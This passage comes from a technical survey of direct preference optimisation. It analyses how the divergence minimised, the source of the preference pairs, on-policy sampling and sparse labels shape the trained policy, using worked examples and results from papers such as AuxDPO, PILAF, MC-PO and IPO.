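The limit is useful for DPO only if the results at small K are close to it. We can test this with the second three-response example, where the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78 and the target gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Suppose the policy's probabilities must be proportional to 0.20e^θ, 0.02e^−θ and 0.78, where only θ can vary, so the policy cannot make both A and B more likely relative to C. The table shows the policy that minimises the expected K-response loss with soft labels and β = 1.

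| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| K = 10 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| K = 100 | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.83 |
| K → ∞ (forward KL) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Reverse KL, starting from the reference | 0.81 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |

(Reverse KL has a second minimum with A and B exchanged.)

With K = 2, the policy gives B almost no probability, even though the target gives B as much as A. This happens because the reference produces A ten times as often as B. Pairs of A and C are therefore ten times as common as pairs of B and C, and training fits them at the expense of the rarer pairs. B appears in only 4% of pairs, but in 87% of groups of 100 responses.

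Ordinary DPO does not always neglect a good response in this way. In the first example, where the reference is uniform, the loss is symmetric in A and B and convex in θ, so it is lowest at θ = 0 for every K, including K = 2.

The speed of convergence depends on how unequal the responses' weights are. If we keep the same target but set β = 0.1, the rewards shrink tenfold, and labellers prefer A to C only 57% of the time and B to C 63% of the time. K = 2 now gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.62, 0.002 and 0.38, and the limit gives 0.61, 0.002 and 0.38. The theorem of Ji and colleagues then describes ordinary DPO well, but the divergence it describes is between tempered distributions and no longer stops the policy from giving B almost no probability. Minimizing this forward KL can therefore produce a policy that most people would call mode-seeking.

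### Likelihood estimation with one noise sample

A different derivation reaches the same gradient without a limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, treat preference training as maximum likelihood for an unnormalised model. They define

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) · (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β / Z_θ(x),

where μ is a distribution that supplies samples. If μ is the reference, p_θ is the tempered policy. The negative log-likelihood of an observed response y₀ is −β log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) + log Z_θ(x), and the difficulty is again the normaliser.

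Noise-contrastive estimation avoids computing Z_θ by training the model to tell a real observation from samples of noise. Chen and colleagues use the ranking version, which trains the model to identify one observation, y₀, mixed with M noise samples. This amounts to estimating Z_θ by the average of (π_θ/π_ref)^β over all M + 1 responses. With M = 1, the loss is exactly DPO's, with y₀ as the chosen response and the noise sample as the rejected one.

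One noise sample gives a poor estimate of Z_θ, but it need not change the optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of log Z_θ is unbiased if y₀ comes from p_θ. In training, y₀ is supposed to come from the distribution being fitted, so this condition holds when p_θ equals that distribution, and the full gradient then averages to zero for any M. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* similarly concludes that its K-response loss has the same optimum for every K above 1 if the policy can be any distribution. *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (2024) adds that the ranking version is consistent under weaker assumptions than the standard one.

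Chen and colleagues make a mistake in connecting this to the target. They assume that y₀ comes from π*, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). But p_θ contains the ratio of the policy to π_ref, raised to the power β, so fitting p_θ to π* with μ = π_ref gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β²). At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times too large. To recover π*, y₀ has to come from the tempered target, proportional to π_ref exp(r), which is the same as π* when β = 1.

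### Chosen responses are not draws from the target

In a real dataset, the chosen response is the winner of a comparison. If the reference produced all the competing responses, the limit described earlier for Pref-FT applies. A response is chosen from a pair at most twice as often as the reference produces it, and from K responses at most K times as often.

Suppose a prompt has one excellent response, G, which the reference model produces once in a thousand samples, and the other responses are all equally good but worse than G. Suppose also that the target distribution gives G a probability of one half. Even if labellers always recognise G, it is the chosen response in only 0.2% of pairs. With K = 8 responses per prompt, G is chosen 0.8% of the time, and K must reach 693 before G is chosen half the time.

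The labels would also be less reliable than that. With β = 0.1, this target corresponds to a reward lead of 0.69, so labellers prefer G to another response only two thirds of the time. G is then the chosen response in 0.13% of pairs. The tempered target gives G a probability of 0.2%, so the premise fails there too, though by much less.

DPO can still reach the target from such pairs because it also uses the rejected responses. G wins its comparisons at odds of two to one. Raising these odds to the power 1/β = 10 gives about a thousand to one, enough to lift G's probability from 0.001 to one half. The optimum depends on how often G wins when it appears, not on how often it appears. But a finite dataset needs to contain G for this to work, and raising the measured odds to the tenth power also amplifies small errors in them.

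So noise-contrastive estimation explains the form of DPO's loss and the role of the rejected response, but it doesn't justify treating chosen responses as samples of ideal behaviour.

### Testing the choice of rejected responses

If rejected responses serve to estimate the normaliser, the most useful ones should be those that p_θ makes likely, because the exact gradient averages over p_θ. Chen and colleagues base their algorithm, MC-PO, on contrastive divergence, an older method that estimates this gradient from a short chain of samples. MC-PO takes several candidates for each prompt and picks the rejected one with probability proportional to its (π_θ/π_ref)^β. Candidates whose probability has risen most during training are therefore the most likely to have it lowered.

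This resembles the K-response gradient, which pushes down each rejected response in proportion to its model share. However, MC-PO puts the selected response into the DPO loss, whose factor σ(…) also grows with the rejected response's implicit reward. The implicit reward therefore affects both the selection and the weighting, so the method is not a plain estimate of the likelihood gradient.

The main experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one, the second was dropped to reduce noise, and the other five were candidates for the rejected response. The DPO runs used one of these five, picked at random. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 for Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised fine-tuning, on two sets of instructions. Mistral Large was the judge, and each setting had three training runs.

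| Rejected responses used at once | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 66.2 |

Raising K from 2 to 4 with random choices made almost no difference. The standard deviation across runs was above two points for ordinary DPO, so the changes in the "random" columns could easily be noise. MC-PO's gains are more consistent, and it also beat DPO on Mistral-7B. Picking the candidate with the lowest weight gave worse and more variable results, as the theory predicts. Always picking the candidate with the highest weight did about as well as sampling when all five candidates were available.

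A rejected response can be too similar to the chosen one. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made an extra candidate by swapping two tokens of the chosen response. When DPO always used this near-copy as the rejected response, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1%. Selecting the rejected response at random from a pool that included the near-copy gave 23.6%, and MC-PO gave 29.0%. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause likelihood displacement.

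These results only weakly support the likelihood account. Nectar's responses come from neither the target nor the reference, and a win rate does not measure how accurately a method estimates a normaliser. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its own candidates, MC-PO led DPO by only 0.8 points on Arena-Hard, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the candidates.

Their comparison also includes EXO, the reverse-KL method of Ji and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B trained on Nectar, EXO scored 26.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, about seven points below DPO on both. It also scored below DPO on Mistral-7B, though results varied widely between runs, and roughly matched DPO on the instruction-tuned model. EXO's advantage on Pythia-2.8B did not appear on these models.

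More responses seem to help somewhat when the labels are soft. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the model scored 7.63 with the K-response loss, 7.34 with ordinary DPO, and 7.38 with DPO on all six possible pairs. The last comparison suggests that the gain does not come just from training on more responses, but the difference is small.

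### Cal-DPO and the claim of reverse KL

*Cal-DPO* combines the two accounts in one sentence, describing its contrastive term as a forward KL "with negative gradients". Its theoretical version of that term is the K → ∞ loss with β_π = 1. According to the paper, this loss has the same optimum as weighted supervised learning on the target but a different gradient.

The two gradients are identical when β_π = 1 because the negative part is then zero in expectation, so it cannot make the expected update more mode-seeking. It can still reduce noise when training uses a finite sample, because at the optimum the positive and negative weights cancel on every response, not just on average. In ordinary DPO, β is below 1 and the negative part does contribute to the expected update.

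The second claim is the upper bound on the reverse KL. The calibration term is a squared penalty that pulls log(π_θ/π_ref) towards r/β for each response, and the claimed inequality is

KL(π_θ || π*) ≤ KL(π* || π_θ) + E_{y∼π_ref}[(log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β)²].

The proof first derives a bound in which every response's squared gap counts equally, then replaces the sum with an average over the reference, which gives the gap of a rare response almost no weight. Suppose there are two responses, both with zero reward, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.9999 and 0.0001. The target is then the same as the reference. If the policy gives each response probability one half, the reverse KL is 3.91, but the right-hand side of the bound is only 0.69 + 0.49 = 1.18. The bound therefore fails in the case a reverse KL should penalise, when the policy often produces a response that the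 reference almost never does.

Calibration also leaves out the target's log Z term, so the log-ratios can match r/β everywhere only when Z = 1. *Cal-DPO* sets the reward to ½ for every chosen response and −½ for every rejected one, and reports using β = 0.001, which makes the target log-ratios +500 and −500. If a chosen response has a log-probability of −90 under the reference, its log-ratio cannot exceed +90, because its probability cannot exceed one.

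With these settings, the derivative of the calibration term at the start of training has magnitude 1,000 for each response, against one half for the contrastive term. Training therefore mostly pushes the probability of every chosen response up and that of every rejected one down, with nearly constant force. That may well explain why the chosen responses stop losing probability. The reported gains over DPO are large on some benchmarks, such as 34.9% against 21.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but they are not evidence that the method minimises a reverse KL.

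## How the source of the pairs changes the solution

In the last K = 2 example, DPO neglected a good response because the reference rarely produced it, so few pairs contained it. Pairs from another source, labelled by the same people, could have led to a different policy.

### A projection weighted by the pairs

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee give the general result in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Let n(y, y′) be the number of times the dataset compares y with y′. According to their Proposition 1, the policy that minimises DPO's expected loss also minimises

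Σ n(y, y′) KL(p*(y ≻ y′) || p_θ(y ≻ y′)),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs. They describe this as a projection. Among the reward functions that the model can express as implicit rewards, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices are closest to the labellers' choices, and the counts determine what "closest" means. (They call the divergence a reverse KL, although the true probabilities come first.)

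If the target is attainable, π_θ = π* makes every term zero, so how often each pair is compared doesn't change the minimum. The comparisons only have to link all the responses, directly or indirectly. For example, comparing A with C and B with C determines the difference between A and B.

Under misspecification, no policy makes every term zero. Improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, so the solution fits the more common pair better.

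### Three mixes of pairs

The first three-response example shows how much the source of the pairs can matter. The target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The reference is uniform, β = 1, and the policy's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The implicit reward differences are then θ for A over C, −θ for B over C, and 2θ for A over B. Labellers prefer A to C 98% of the time, prefer B to C equally often, and are indifferent between A and B.

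Let a, b and c be the shares of A–C, B–C and A–B pairs in the data. Setting the derivative of DPO's loss to zero gives

a[σ(θ) − 0.98] + b[σ(θ) − 0.02] + 2c[σ(2θ) − 0.5] = 0.

The loss is convex in θ, so there is one solution for each mix.

| A–C : B–C : A–B | θ | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.905 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.185 | 0.307 | 0.440 | 0.881 |
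| A–C only | 3.90 | 0.980 | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 3.180 | 0.680 |

Equal counts give the forward-KL solution exactly. With A–C pairs alone, the policy comes very close to one of the two reverse-KL solutions, whose reverse KL is 0.678. Every row uses the same loss, labellers and target, so we cannot determine from the loss formula alone whether DPO will be mass-covering or mode-seeking.

Drawing both responses independently from the uniform reference produces equal counts of the three pairs, ignoring pairs of identical responses, which have no effect on training. A model that generates each of A and C three times as often as B produces the 3 : 1 : 1 mix, and a model that never generates B produces only A–C pairs.

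In the last case, B's probability falls from a third to almost zero, even though no labeller saw B. This happens because the restricted policy can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. If each response had its own logit, the first two mixes would both lead to the target, while the third would leave B's probability undetermined.

The resemblance to reverse KL in the last row also has a different cause. Reverse KL would keep whichever good response was most likely under the starting policy, but here the preference data determine which one remains. With only B–C pairs, DPO would keep B from any starting policy.

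### A preference reversal

With different rewards, an unbalanced mix of pairs can make the policy worse than the reference. Gopalan and colleagues use the same restricted policy and a uniform reference, but give A, B and C rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is now the best response. Nearly all the pairs compare A with C.

Since A beats C, training on only A–C pairs raises θ, which makes A more likely and B less likely. With β = 1, the solution is θ = 1. The policy then gives A 67%, B 9% and C 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward, because the reference policy scores 2 on RLHF's objective and the best policy must score at least as much. RLHF's solution is θ ≈ −1, which gives B 66%.

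Equal counts would avoid the reversal and give B 48%. Poor coverage by the reference does not cause the reversal, since the reference gives every response a probability of one third. Noisy labels and a failure to minimise the loss don't cause it either, because the example assumes unlimited labels and exact minimisation.

The proposition requires a large β because its proof approximates the implicit rewards by a linear function of θ. In this example the rewards are exactly linear up to a shift, so the reversal occurs at any β, though it gets smaller as β increases.

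### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. Without a constraint, the offsets could account for all of the reward and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO restricts them to values that would not change RLHF's solution.

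To find those values, the derivation approximates RLHF's objective near the reference. There the best parameters depend on the reward only through the average of r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) over the reference. Any offset for which this average is zero leaves the solution unchanged. AuxDPO therefore minimises

−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l)

averaged over the pairs, plus a penalty on the squared length of the average of δ ∇log π_ref.

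In the reversal example, the gradients of log π_ref for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so A and B must have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 for both and θ = −0.5 fit all three kinds of pair exactly, and B gets 51% of the probability. The counts no longer matter as long as each kind of pair occurs.

AuxDPO does not always reach RLHF's solution, though. In the earlier example, where A and B are equally good, it gives both an offset of 3.9 and leaves θ at 0 for any mix that includes all three pairs. At β = 1, θ = 0 is the local maximum of the reverse KL, between RLHF's two solutions. The guarantee covers only large β, and in this example RLHF's solution is also θ = 0 when β exceeds 1.3. So AuxDPO removes the dependence on the counts without necessarily making DPO mode-seeking.

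The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the original model, for three models trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher probability than the worse one. The tests used a benchmark of preference pairs and pairs made from exam questions.

| Model | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO |
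|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | +32.4 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +14.1 | +43.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 | +11.3 | +22.2 |

When Llama-3.1-8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%.

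AuxDPO's advantage was especially large in further runs that trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This would be expected if misspecification were the cause, since a model with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer reward functions. But AuxDPO also adds two free offsets for each pair, which could compensate for a mistaken label as easily as for a reward the model cannot express. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they measure accuracy rather than how widely the policy spreads its probability.

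### Pairs from other models

*DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good response pair, sorts preference datasets by where the responses come from and how they are labeled. In some datasets, one model writes both responses and a reward model labels them. In others, such as the common version of UltraFeedback, the two responses come from different models. In a third kind, the stronger model's response is always labeled as chosen, with no comparison of the two.

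When one author writes both responses and the labels reflect readers' preferences, the pair counts are proportional to q(y)q(y′), where q is the author's distribution. Using two different authors changes these counts but not p*. Always labelling the stronger model's response as chosen changes p* as well. Suppose the stronger model writes A 80% of the time and B 10%, while the weaker model writes them equally often. A is then the chosen response in eight out of nine pairs that contain both, even if readers like A and B equally. DPO would therefore favour A over B even if the policy could represent any distribution.

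*CroCo* (2026), which applies DPO across languages, tested whether a model can learn as well from another model's pairs as from its own. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own pairs. When it trained on pairs from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed the same or fell slightly. Poor data alone probably doesn't explain this, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own pairs. Still, this is only one swap, and pairs that help a 3-billion-parameter model may not help a larger one much.

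### What changes when the pairs follow the policy

On-policy training samples new pairs from the current policy. Within one batch, DPO still minimises the weighted sum of pairwise KL divergences, and on-policy sampling affects only the weights. But over many batches the weights change as the policy changes, which can lead to a different final policy.

The gradient shows why. Write Δr* for the true reward difference between the responses in a pair and Δr̂ for the implicit one. Averaged over labels,

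∇L_DPO = −E[(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂)) ∇Δr̂].

If both differences are small, σ is nearly a straight line with slope ¼, so the factor in brackets is close to ¼(Δr* − Δr̂). Now let the two responses be independent draws from π_θ. For independent draws, the average product of two differences is twice a covariance, and ∇log π_θ averages zero under π_θ. The gradient then becomes

∇L_DPO ≈ (β²/2) ∇KL(π_θ || π*).

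When reward differences are small, on-policy DPO follows the gradient of the reverse KL. This result depends on drawing fresh pairs at each step and not differentiating through the sampling. It does not hold for a fixed dataset, even one the model generated before training.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, proved a closely related identity for the penalty that keeps a policy near the reference. Near the start of training, DPO's loss contains a squared penalty on differences in log π_θ/π_ref. On pairs from the current policy, this penalty has the same gradient direction as KL(π_θ || π_ref), but on fixed pairs it does not. In a toy example with mixtures of Gaussians, the fixed-pair penalty had several local minima, some far from the reference. In a summarisation task, the two penalties rose together when β was large, but this relationship weakened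 when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference.

To check the effect on the three-response example, we draw the pairs from the current policy, so the A–C, B–C and A–B pairs occur in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1. The table compares the original rewards with the smaller ones from the section on forward KL, where β is 0.1 and the rewards of A and B exceed C's by 0.39. The target π* is the same in both cases.

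| Method | β = 1, lead of 3.9 | β = 0.1, lead of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from the reference | θ = 0 | θ = 0 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | θ = 0 | θ = ±3.46 |
| Reverse KL | θ = ±3.46 | θ = ±3.46 |

When rewards are small, on-policy sampling makes the policy drop a good response instead of spreading evenly. The value θ = 0 is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If A becomes slightly more probable than B by chance, A–C pairs become more common than B–C pairs, and training on them makes A more probable still.

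With large rewards the same feedback exists, but it is too weak to stop the A–B pairs, where labellers choose A and B equally often, from pulling the policy back to θ = 0. The logistic function limits how strongly a pair can move the policy. At θ = 0, the factor for an A–C pair is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, whereas the straight-line approximation would give 0.98.

So on-policy pairs can change the divergence that training effectively minimises, but only when the policy cannot match the target, π*. When it can, both kinds of DPO have their optimum at π*, and the source of the pairs affects only how quickly and accurately training approaches it.

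### Correcting the on-policy gradient

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) noticed the same mismatch between on-policy DPO and the RLHF objective, and their method, *PILAF*, changes the sampling to correct it. For some pairs, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy. For the rest, it draws one from a distribution proportional to π_θ exp(r̂_θ) and the other from one proportional to π_θ exp(−r̂_θ).

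Together, these draws produce each pair in proportion to π_θ(y₁)π_θ(y₂)[1 + cosh(Δr̂)]. The slope of the logistic function at Δr̂ is 1/[2 + 2cosh(Δr̂)], so the extra sampling exactly cancels the flattening of the curve. With a suitable weight on each prompt, DPO's gradient matches that of the RLHF objective up to an error that is second-order in Δr* − Δr̂. Under misspecification, Δr̂ may never get close to Δr*. At θ = 3.46 in the example with β = 1, the true reward difference between B and C is +3.9 and the implicit reward difference is −3.46.

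The practical version replaces the two distributions with token-by-token approximations and uses them to generate half the pairs. Feng and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's HH prompts, with β = 0.1 and a reward model in place of human labellers. The model generated a new dataset at the start of each round in the iterative setting, and new pairs at every step in the online setting.

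| Setting | Sampling | Average reward | KL from reference | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, round 2 | Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative, round 2 | *PILAF* | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | *PILAF* | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The RLHF objective equals a constant minus β KL(π_θ || π*), so a policy that scores higher here is also closer to the target in reverse KL. *PILAF* was closer by 13.8 in the iterative setting and 6.9 in the online one. Ordinary on-policy DPO had therefore not minimised the reverse KL when training stopped. More training might have narrowed the gap, so this result does not show that the two methods would converge to different policies.

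### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Tajwar and colleagues compared on-policy and offline training on the bandit and length tasks described earlier. For each prompt, the on-policy version sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model, and built pairs from the ranking. In the bandit task, on-policy IPO learned faster and reached a higher reward than offline IPO, whether the best responses were rare or common under the reference.

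On-policy DPO did best, ahead of offline DPO, PPO and on-policy weighted supervised learning, in the two length tasks where the preferred responses were far from the reference model's usual output. When the preferred length was already typical of the reference model, all the methods performed about the same. In the length tasks, the reward model was trained on the same kind of preference data as offline DPO, so on-policy DPO's advantage did not require new human judgements.

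Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient complement each other. Sampling adds responses that the original data lacked, and the negative gradient makes better use of each batch. These two effects explain the speed of on-policy DPO, so no change of divergence is needed to account for it. The tasks cannot test for such a change because each reward has a single peak.

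### Why fresh pairs can speed up learning

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage statistically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They assume that the target is attainable, so in their analysis the source of the pairs affects only the accuracy of the result.

In the second three-response example, only about 4% of pairs sampled from the reference compare B, the rare good response, with another response. Once the policy is near the target, about half of the pairs sampled from it include that comparison. Each round of training makes the next round's pairs more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

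Their theory describes a policy proportional to π_ref exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. Their coverage number, C, compares how much the features vary under the target and under the sampling policy. If C is 100, some combination of features may vary 100 times as much under the target as under the sampling policy, so the sampled pairs contain little information about that combination. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the reference and the target.

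In each round, the algorithm samples a batch of pairs from the current policy and minimises DPO's loss on that batch, always with the original reference. To bring the parameters within ε of the target's, the two approaches need roughly the following numbers of pairs, where R is the largest distance that the analysis allows:

- Offline, with pairs from the reference: at least C/ε² in the worst case.
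- On-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), spread over about log(R/ε) rounds.

With offline training, poor coverage raises the number of pairs needed at every level of accuracy. On-policy training still needs a first batch of at least about C pairs, but after that, the number of pairs needed for higher accuracy hardly depends on the starting policy. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy.

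These figures show how the bounds scale and are not estimates for a real model. The on-policy bound has a constant above 2,800 when βR = 1, before including factors that depend on the number of features. The results also assume that the labels follow the true preferences. The same on-policy guarantee holds for both directions of KL, as expected when the policy can match the target. If it cannot, the results need an additional error term, and we cannot tell from the theory which good responses the policy would lose.

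Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to cover all the features. In theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. This result suggests that the benefit comes from informative pairs, which need not all come from the current policy.

In a test on TL;DR summaries with Pythia-1.4B, a reward model labeled the pairs. The win rate and reward of ordinary on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's pairs, stopped improving early and then got worse.

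They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Over three on-policy rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. After three offline passes, it was 41.3%. But the on-policy model was also trained on three times as many different pairs. A fairer test would train the offline model on the same number of different pairs, all sampled from the reference model, to separate the effect of on-policy pairs from the effect of more data.

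The solution also depends on the reference used in later rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, then after K rounds of exact optimisation the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β), the same as dividing β by K. Repeating this indefinitely leaves only the responses with the highest reward, even if the policy can represent any distribution. Kim, Yun and colleagues observed that REBEL, a related method that updates its reference in this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the changing reference reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

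### When other models' pairs work better

A model's own responses are not always the best source of preference pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Llama-3 did better with on-policy pairs in both rounds. Zephyr benefited from on-policy pairs after a first round on off-policy ones, and Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs in both rounds.

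On the study's interpretation, these results reflect two stages: a model first needs to acquire preferences from outside and can then refine them on its own responses. This is compatible with the coverage theory, because on-policy sampling helps only after the model has begun producing good responses. If Phi-2 rarely wrote good responses, pairs from a stronger model would have been its only practical way to learn about them.

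Another reason to use existing pairs is that online training needs a person or a reward model to label new responses throughout. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise that requires less labeling, in which the model generates one batch of pairs before training and developers mix it with an existing off-policy dataset. The generated pairs are on-policy only at the start. As the policy moves away from the model that generated them, the weights on those pairs stay fixed, and the approximation to reverse KL no longer applies.

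## What limited data and poor coverage leave undetermined

Most of the examples so far have unlimited labels for every pair in the data. Real preference datasets usually have one label per pair, and many have only one pair per prompt. With so few labels, very different policies can have the same DPO loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which of them training produces.

### One pair, labelled once

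Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with probability 0.25 under the reference. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a labeller preferred W to L. The other two responses, G (good) and B (bad), do not appear in the data. Since the reference probabilities are equal, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(W)/π_θ(L))) = log(1 + (π_θ(L)/π_θ(W))^β).

The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It never reaches a minimum, but it approaches zero as L's probability falls towards zero relative to W's. It does not depend on the probabilities of G and B. With β = 1, all three policies in the table have a loss of 0.001.

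| Policy | W | L | G | B | KL(π_θ \|\| π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the chosen response | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Spread over everything but L | 0.333 | 0.0003 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.29 |
| Concentrated on an unseen bad response | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.38 |

A smaller β only raises the ratio that a given loss requires. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.001 requires W to be 10³⁰ times as likely as L, which for responses of 100 tokens is an average factor of only two per token.

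The policy that training converges towards depends on how the model is parametrised. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent raises W's logit, lowers L's by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged, so W ends up with nearly all the probability. In the earlier example with a shared hidden state, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" also takes the loss to zero, but nearly all the probability ends up on "Yes", which is not in the pair.

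### When preferences look certain

The penalty for moving away from the reference might seem to rule out such extreme policies. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed why it does not. They treat RLHF and DPO as special cases of maximising

E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that generated the data, and Ψ is an increasing function. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

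This Ψ has no upper limit. It rises about as much when a response's chance of winning goes from 99% to 99.6% as when it goes from 50% to 73%. If labellers always prefer y to y′, the reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability for any β. β restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to certain.

Few real preferences are certain, but small samples make them look that way. If 80% of labellers prefer y, three independent labels will all favour y about half the time. A single label always makes the preference look certain, and 20% of the time it favours the less preferred response.

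RLHF learns from the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. In practice, its reward model does not fit infinite rewards, partly because developers regularise it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the policy near the reference policy, and that DPO loses this protection because it does not train a separate reward model.

Their alternative is IPO, which sets Ψ(q) = q, so that certainty is worth no more than 1. Its loss for a pair is proportional to

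[log(π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β)]².

IPO gives the margin a finite target, which shrinks as β grows. With two responses, a uniform reference and labellers who always prefer the first response, IPO gives that response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's solution gives it a probability of 1 in every case. In a test with three responses and one label for each pair (A over B, B over C and A over C), DPO converged to always producing A at every β tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

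*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that, because IPO's target is fixed, more evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the gap between their log-probabilities. With only the labels A over B and B over C, and assuming a uniform reference, IPO sets the log-probability of A above that of C by 1/β. Adding the label A over C reduces this gap to 2/(3β).

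IPO also does not determine the probability of unseen responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far the policy moves from the reference. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three responses, a uniform reference and data that compare only the first two. If labellers always prefer the first and β = 1, IPO makes it 1.65 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 satisfy this, and so do 0.005, 0.003 and 0.992.

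### Minimisers on a finite dataset

Fisch and colleagues extend the single-pair result to a dataset of many pairs, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. For any β, minimising DPO's loss then makes every chosen response infinitely more likely than its rejected partner, relative to the reference. The minimisers are exactly the policies for which the total probability of the rejected responses tends to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small.

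The minimisers therefore include policies that almost never produce any response from the dataset. β affects how fast training approaches a minimiser but not which policies are minimisers. Fisch and colleagues compare this to overfitting, except that an overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too often, while these policies may hardly ever produce even the preferred responses.

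The result describes the set of minimisers but does not determine which one training will approach. Under the same assumptions, gradient descent from the reference policy approaches a harmless minimiser. The logits of all chosen responses rise by the same amount, while those of unseen responses stay fixed. In the limit, the policy is the reference restricted to the chosen responses, so its samples would look mass-covering.

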